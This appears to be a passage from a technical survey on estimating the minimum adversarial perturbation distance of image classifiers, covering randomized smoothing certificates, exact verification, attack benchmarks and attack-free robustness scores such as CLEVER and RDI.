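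A large radius requires a network that classifies very noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. It was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images.

### Divergences between noise distributions

The certificate can also be derived from the KL divergence between the noisy versions of two inputs. The outsider chose the noise, so they can calculate this divergence without any queries. For isotropic Gaussian noise around x and around x + δ, it is ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Zhang and colleagues instead measure the divergence between a model's output distributions.

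By the data processing inequality, applying the same classifier to both sets of noisy inputs can't increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the vote shares at x and x + δ is therefore at most ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). If the votes at x are 99% to 1%, a tie at x + δ requires a divergence of 1.61, so g's output can't change while ‖δ‖₂ is below 1.80σ.

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, repeats this argument with several divergences. The table gives the radii for votes of 99% to 1%, calculated from the bounds in that paper:

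| Measure of difference between the noise distributions | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| None (Cohen and colleagues' direct proof) | 2.33σ |
| Rényi divergence, best order | 1.91σ |
| KL divergence | 1.80σ |
| Chi-squared | 1.80σ |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.43σ |
| Total variation | 1.32σ |

KL divergence is a special case of Rényi divergence. Hayes's formula for KL gives only 1.27σ because it uses ‖δ‖₂²/σ², which is the divergence for Gaussians with variance σ²/2.

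All of these are f-divergences or simple functions of them. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0 (not the classifier here), the f-divergence of a distribution ν′ from ν is the average of f(ν′/ν) under ν, where ν′/ν is the ratio of their densities. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, by Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), uses them to certify classifiers smoothed with any kind of noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the result as a small optimisation problem:

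minimise ζ_a − ζ_b subject to ζ_a + ζ_b + ζ_c = 1 and D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ

Here θ lists the shares of votes at x for the top class, the runner-up and all other classes together, and ζ lists possible shares after the perturbation, none of them negative. The limit τ is the largest divergence between noise distributions that an allowed perturbation can cause. If the minimum isn't negative, no allowed perturbation can make the top class lose the vote. A different kind of noise or perturbation changes only τ in the calculation.

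The problem can include several divergences at once, each with its own limit. The tight radius of 2.33σ comes from the hockey-stick divergences, which measure how far the probability of any set of inputs under the shifted noise can exceed β times its probability under the original noise. Rose and Oprea apply the framework to attackers who tamper with training data. They randomise the training set as well as the test input, so τ limits the divergence between two random training sets.

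### Certificates from non-isotropic noise

Isotropic Gaussian noise certifies only ℓ2 balls, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an extension to regions that reach further in some directions than in others. For Gaussian noise with an invertible covariance Σ, the extension follows from a change of variables. Rescaling the input by Σ^(−1/2) makes the noise isotropic with variance 1, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies because it assumes nothing about the classifier. With two classes, the prediction of g is then constant for every δ with

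√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This region is an ellipsoid, and computing it doesn't require the boundary normal. With variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and 1% of copies changing class, it extends 0.47 along the first feature and 0.23 along the second. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is the shorter of the two, 0.23. The half-space estimate for the same noise is the distance to a plane with normal w that touches the ellipsoid, so it ranges from 0.23 to 0.47 depending on w.

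If the noise is confined to a subspace, such as the low-frequency patterns, the ellipsoid has no width outside that subspace. Any perturbation with a component outside the subspace makes the KL divergence between the two noise distributions infinite, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is zero, no matter how few of the noisy copies change class.

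## How close the estimates come to the true minimum

Measuring the error of a black-box estimate requires knowing the true minimum distance. Formal verification can compute this distance almost exactly for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers usually compare the estimate with the shortest perturbation found by many white-box attacks, whose length is only an upper bound on the minimum. Some theorems also bound the error for inputs close to the decision boundary.

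### Exact minima on a small network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) computed minimum distances with Reluplex, a solver for networks built from piecewise-linear units. For a given distance and wrong label, Reluplex either finds a perturbation within that distance that produces the label or proves that none exists. A binary search over distances then locates the minimum to within 0.001. The solver's constraints can express the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms but not ℓ2.

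They trained a network with 24 neurons in each hidden layer on MNIST and made a second version with adversarial training. For ten digits and nine wrong labels each, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and then searched for something shorter. The table covers the cases in which the solver finished:

| Network and norm | Cases solved | Mean length, Carlini–Wagner | Mean length, exact | Average gap per case |
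|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because it has too few cases. The solved cases also tend to be closest to the boundary. On the ordinary network, the attack's perturbations had a mean ℓ∞ length of 0.063 over all 90 cases and 0.042 over the 38 solved ones.

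Individual errors could be much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Random steps before the descent didn't help much, but a small step toward the true solution did. Large errors also tended to occur together for the same digit, so taking the shortest of its nine targeted perturbations doesn't reliably remove them.

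The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' distances more accurately than the distances themselves. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the exact mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's estimates rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An attack that overestimates by a similar percentage on two models can still measure their relative robustness accurately.

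*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that later solvers are faster, but that this type of exact computation doesn't scale to large networks. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) instead searches a grid of inputs. If the shortest successful perturbation on the grid has length d′, the true minimum lies between d′ − w/2 and d′, where w is the width of a grid cell. The proof requires a limit on how fast each class's confidence can change, and a grid fine enough that no label can change between its points without being detected.

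### An error bound near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of a simple white-box estimate. Starting at x, they follow the gradient's direction in a straight line until the label changes. The distance t to that crossing is never shorter than the true ℓ2 minimum D. For two classes, they prove that

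t/ρ < D ≤ t

for every input within some distance σ of the boundary. The factor ρ lies between √2 and 2, so even the best guarantee allows t to be 41% too long. The guaranteed region also shrinks to nothing as ρ approaches √2.

If the margin has a gradient of length at least G near the boundary and a matrix of second derivatives with norm at most H, then for ρ ≈ 1.46 the usable radius σ is at least about 0.135 G/H. With G = 10 and H = 20, this bound is 0.067. A crossing at t = 0.05 is within this radius, so the true distance is between 0.034 and 0.05.

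For inputs further from the boundary, the method guarantees only a lower bound on the distance. If t exceeds ρε for some ε below σ, no perturbation shorter than ε can succeed, because any input that close to the boundary would have a smaller t. For example, a crossing at t = 2 proves only that the boundary is at least about 0.067 away.

The proof assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, that the boundary is bounded, and that the gradient is never zero on it. ReLU networks don't satisfy the first assumption, though Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for the network. Computing the largest valid σ would require knowing every point where the gradient vanishes, so they estimate it by comparing t with the result of a global search. In their tests, the estimate was accurate near the boundary, and strong attacks found no perturbation shorter than the predicted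 lower bounds. Those bounds are not proven when σ is estimated.

The proof's only requirement for the gradient is that it be less than 45 degrees from the boundary normal. The proof should therefore also cover a direction estimated from queries, if that direction is within the same limit. On a CIFAR-10 image, reaching that limit (a cosine of about 0.71) takes about 1,540 slopes along random directions, measured from the model's probabilities, or about 4,800 label queries around a boundary point.

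### The best of many white-box attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, the reference is the shortest perturbation that any of them found. Their score for an attack is equivalent to

score = (R − mean distance of the attack) / (R − mean reference distance)

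where R is the largest reference distance and any longer distance counts as R. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the reference on every image.

An attack that scores 95% can produce perturbations that are, on average, more than 5% too long. For example, if the reference distances average 0.5 and the largest is 2, the attack's average is 0.575, which is 15% too long.

On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ2 attacks scored 92.9% and the best ℓ∞ attack 97.6%, averaged over one undefended and four defended models. Different implementations of the same attack could be far apart. The table compares versions of APGD, an attack for fixed budgets that Cinà and colleagues turned into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeds:

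| Data and norm | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | 25.6% (ART library) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART library) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

The ART version starts from five random points instead of one, so it uses up its passes before it can try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code and AdvLib minimise different loss functions.

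Two library versions of DeepFool scored only 40.6% and 32.3% under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. Papers that compare a black-box attack with DeepFool may therefore be using a loose upper bound on the minimum norm as their baseline.

Scionis and colleagues used the same kind of score in July 2026 to evaluate combinations of attacks on 30 robust models. Their reference comes from seven minimum-norm attacks. They also aimed all seven at particular wrong classes and ran five from several starting points. They don't report scores for single attacks, but they do score AutoAttack, the standard combination of four. On 13 models they hadn't used to choose their own combinations, AutoAttack scored between 93.7% and 100% under ℓ2 and between 98.3% and 99.7% under ℓ∞. Their own combination, with 12,000 passes per image, scored at least 98.4% under ℓ2 and 99.1% under ℓ∞.

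The difference was largest for one ImageNet model at an ℓ2 budget of 3. AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, while the new combination left 15.5%. About a quarter of the images that appeared robust under AutoAttack had an adversarial perturbation within the budget.

More passes can only shorten the distances found, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if a low-compute evaluation already finds shorter distances than a full evaluation of an older model. This determines the models' ranking on the benchmark but doesn't show which is more robust, because the older model's distances are also upper bounds that a better attack might shorten.

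The smallest perturbation found by a large pool of attacks can still be larger than the true minimum if all the attacks fail for the same reason. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, warn that most attacks are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks in their pool, so they say it cannot faithfully measure defences that hide gradients.

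### Checking a perturbation without a reference

A perturbation can also be tested on its own. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled DeepFool's perturbations back to the boundary and measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient there. Many of the cosines were well below 1, so those perturbations were not minimal.

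An outsider can make the same check with labels alone. At the boundary point, they query random steps u and record whether the label changes and whether u points along the perturbation or against it. If the perturbation is parallel to the normal, the label should change exactly when u points along the perturbation. On a flat boundary, the share of steps that break this rule equals the angle between the perturbation and the normal, divided by 180 degrees. If 333 of 1,000 steps break it, the angle is about 60 degrees, give or take 3, and the true minimum is about half the perturbation's length. The precision doesn't depend on the number of pixels. A small angle is weaker evidence, because the perturbation may end at a local minimum rather than the global one.

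### Black-box and white-box distances on the same models

Few papers report minimum-norm distances for both kinds of attack on the same model. The table collects the ℓ2 results from earlier sections as ratios. All are for undefended networks:

| Black-box attack | Network or data | Queries | White-box attack | Black-box length divided by white-box length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZOO* (probabilities) | Inception-v3 | 384,000 | Carlini–Wagner | 3.2 |
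| Boundary Attack (labels) | ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | DeepFool | 1.15 |
| Boundary Attack (labels) | ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 |
| Sign-OPT (labels) | MNIST | 14,000 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.24 |
| Sign-OPT (labels) | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.04 |
| Sign-OPT (labels) | CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.52 |
| Sign-OPT (labels) | ImageNet | 30,000 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.98 |
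| Sign-OPT (labels) | ImageNet | 160,000 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.80 |

A ratio below 1 shows that the white-box attack missed the minimum, so Carlini–Wagner's average error of about 12% on the tiny MNIST network doesn't carry over to every network and setting. A ratio near 1 is hard to interpret, since both attacks may have found perturbations well above the minimum.

### Success rates in place of distances

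For ℓ∞ and for adversarially trained models, most comparisons report success rates within a fixed budget instead of distances. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked adversarially trained ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Square Attack uses probabilities, SignFlip uses labels, and TREMBA combines queries with surrogate models:

| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA |
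|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% |

On the ResNet-50, AutoAttack found a perturbation within the budget for 43.84% of the images and Square Attack for only 16.05%. An auditor relying on Square Attack would therefore have missed at least 63% of the images that AutoAttack showed to be vulnerable. These rates don't show how much the black-box attack overestimated the minimum distances, because an attack that failed within the budget might have succeeded at 4.1/255 or only at 40/255.

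TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of images against an undefended ResNet-50. It and BASES, a similar attack, were far less effective against the adversarially trained version, even with four times as many queries. This was partly because the surrogates had ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues added robust surrogates, the success rate of BASES against the Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. They also found that gradients of robust models are more similar to each other than to those of ordinary models, so a black-box attacker who uses a surrogate's gradient direction should choose a surrogate whose training is similar to the target's.

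The RayS results against defended models showed that white-box attacks don't always find more adversarial examples than black-box attacks. AutoAttack includes the black-box Square Attack partly to detect defences that mislead gradient-based attacks.

Zheng and colleagues' *BlackboxBench* also scores attacks by success rate and number of queries, even label-only attacks designed to minimise distance. This favours attacks that get within the perturbation budget quickly, like SurFree, over those that eventually find shorter perturbations, like QEBA. The benchmark covers 29 query-based attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, on ordinary and adversarially trained models. The best label-only attack, CISA, and the best attack using probabilities, MCG, both use surrogate models.

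Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the boundary take more queries to attack, whatever the method. The number of queries therefore roughly indicates distance, though it also depends on the attack and on how well the surrogates match the target.

### CLEVER and the steepest nearby slope

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates a lower bound on the distance without running an attack. If the margin at x is m and its gradient is never longer than L within a distance R of x, the margin can't reach zero before

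min(m/L, R)

The first-order distance divides the margin by the slope at x, while this bound divides it by the steepest slope within a distance R of x. In the earlier example, where the margin at distance s along one direction is 1 − 2s − 3s², the steepest slope within R = 0.5 is 5, so the bound is 1/5 = 0.2. This is below the true distance of 1/3.

The value of L is unknown for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from samples. It computes gradients at many random points around x, divides them into batches, and keeps the longest gradient from each batch. Extreme-value theory describes how these maximum lengths are distributed, so CLEVER fits them with a distribution that has a finite upper limit and uses that limit as L. It repeats this for each rival class and reports the smallest result.

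Brau and colleagues point out that accurate results need many gradient evaluations, and high dimension makes this worse. If the margin in the example belongs to a CIFAR-10 image, a random point within 0.5 of x typically moves only about 0.009 in the direction in which the slope gets steeper. The steepest slope among 10,000 such points would be about 2.2 instead of 5, so m/L would be 0.45, which exceeds the true distance of 0.33. The fitted distribution extends somewhat beyond the largest sample, but the samples contain little evidence of slopes near 5. Random directions miss the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for much the same reason.

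Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that masked gradients can make CLEVER report too large a distance, and that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, the margin stays constant until a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, where it can jump. Nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER returns the full radius R, even if a much shorter perturbation changes the label. The underlying theorem still holds, because L is infinite for a margin that jumps, but CLEVER underestimates L because its samples never land on a jump.

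Weng and colleagues responded with an extension for such defences. It replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This requires access to the model and knowledge of which step to replace.

An outsider has neither, but can detect the jumps by using finite differences with steps longer than the rounding interval. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. Measuring one gradient's length to within 5% takes about 400 queries, so 10,000 sample points would take 4 million. Taking the largest of many noisy lengths would also tend to overestimate L, making the estimated distance too short. Testing a CLEVER score with an attack takes far fewer queries, since a single successful perturbation shorter than the score proves the score is too high.

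### Attack-free scores from 2025 and 2026

*RDI* (2025) proposes a score that needs neither attacks nor gradients. It runs ordinary test images through the network and takes a vector of features for each, with one entry per class. It then computes the average distance from each vector to the centre of its predicted class (IntraD) and the average distance from the class centres to their common centre (InterD). The score is

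RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values are meant to indicate greater robustness. For InterD = 6 and IntraD = 4, it is 0.33. Computing the score took about one-thirtieth as long as a PGD evaluation.

Masked gradients can't distort the RDI score directly, but the score depends only on the network's behaviour at the test images. Two networks that produce identical features for all of those images would get the same score, even if one changed its label at a distance of 0.01 and the other at 1. The score also doesn't correspond to a length in any norm, so finding a short adversarial perturbation can't disprove it, though it could disprove a CLEVER score.

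*RDI* reports a strong correlation with attack success rates, which measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed budget, not the minimum distance. These rates also depend on the attack settings. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack had a limit of 0.1 per pixel but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so starting from the original image, it could change each pixel by at most 0.025.

The 2026 Fisher score of Zhang and colleagues depends on slopes, so it shares CLEVER's weakness. Under the rounding defence described above, λmax would be zero at nearly every image, and the model would look perfectly robust. The score's query-based version also underestimates λmax by a factor of hundreds.

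Attack-free scores may still be useful for a quick first comparison of similar models. If a score changes while the distances found by several attacks stay the same, it is probably measuring something other than robustness.

### Assumptions, errors and checks

The table summarises the main families of estimates. "Too long" means that the reported distance exceeds the true minimum:

| Estimate | Main assumption | Usual error | Check |
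|---|---|---|---|
| First-order distance from probabilities | The margin keeps falling at the same rate | Either direction; too long if rounding hides the slope, too short if outputs are noisy | Query further along a measured direction and compare the margin with the prediction |
| Divergence and Fisher matrix | The output stays as sensitive as it is at x | Too long for confident predictions | Compare with the first-order distance, or repeat closer to the boundary |
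| Largest Fisher value over random directions | Some random direction lies close to the top eigenvector | Far too long | Multiply the average value by d to estimate the trace |
| Normal estimated from labels | The boundary is nearly flat around the sampled point | Too long, especially with few queries | Measure the angle between the perturbation and the normal |
| Queries from a chosen covariance | Most of the normal lies in the favoured directions | Too long, even with many queries | Continue from the final point with isotropic queries |
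| Search over directions | Small turns or block flips lead to the nearest boundary | Too long, because of local minima | Restart from different directions and wrong classes |
| Error rate under random noise | The boundary is flat and the noise is isotropic | Too short if several classes are close, too long if the nearest wrong region is narrow | Repeat with different noise levels; a flat boundary gives the same distance each time |
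| Best of many white-box attacks | At least one attack avoids local minima and masked gradients | Too long | Add black-box attacks; compare with exact minima on a small network |
| CLEVER | The samples reveal the steepest nearby slope | Meant to be too short, but too long if steep regions are rare or gradients are masked | Look for a successful perturbation shorter than the score |
| Class separation (RDI) | Well-separated classes are far from the boundary | No fixed direction, because the score isn't a distance | Compare its ranking of models with distances from several attacks |
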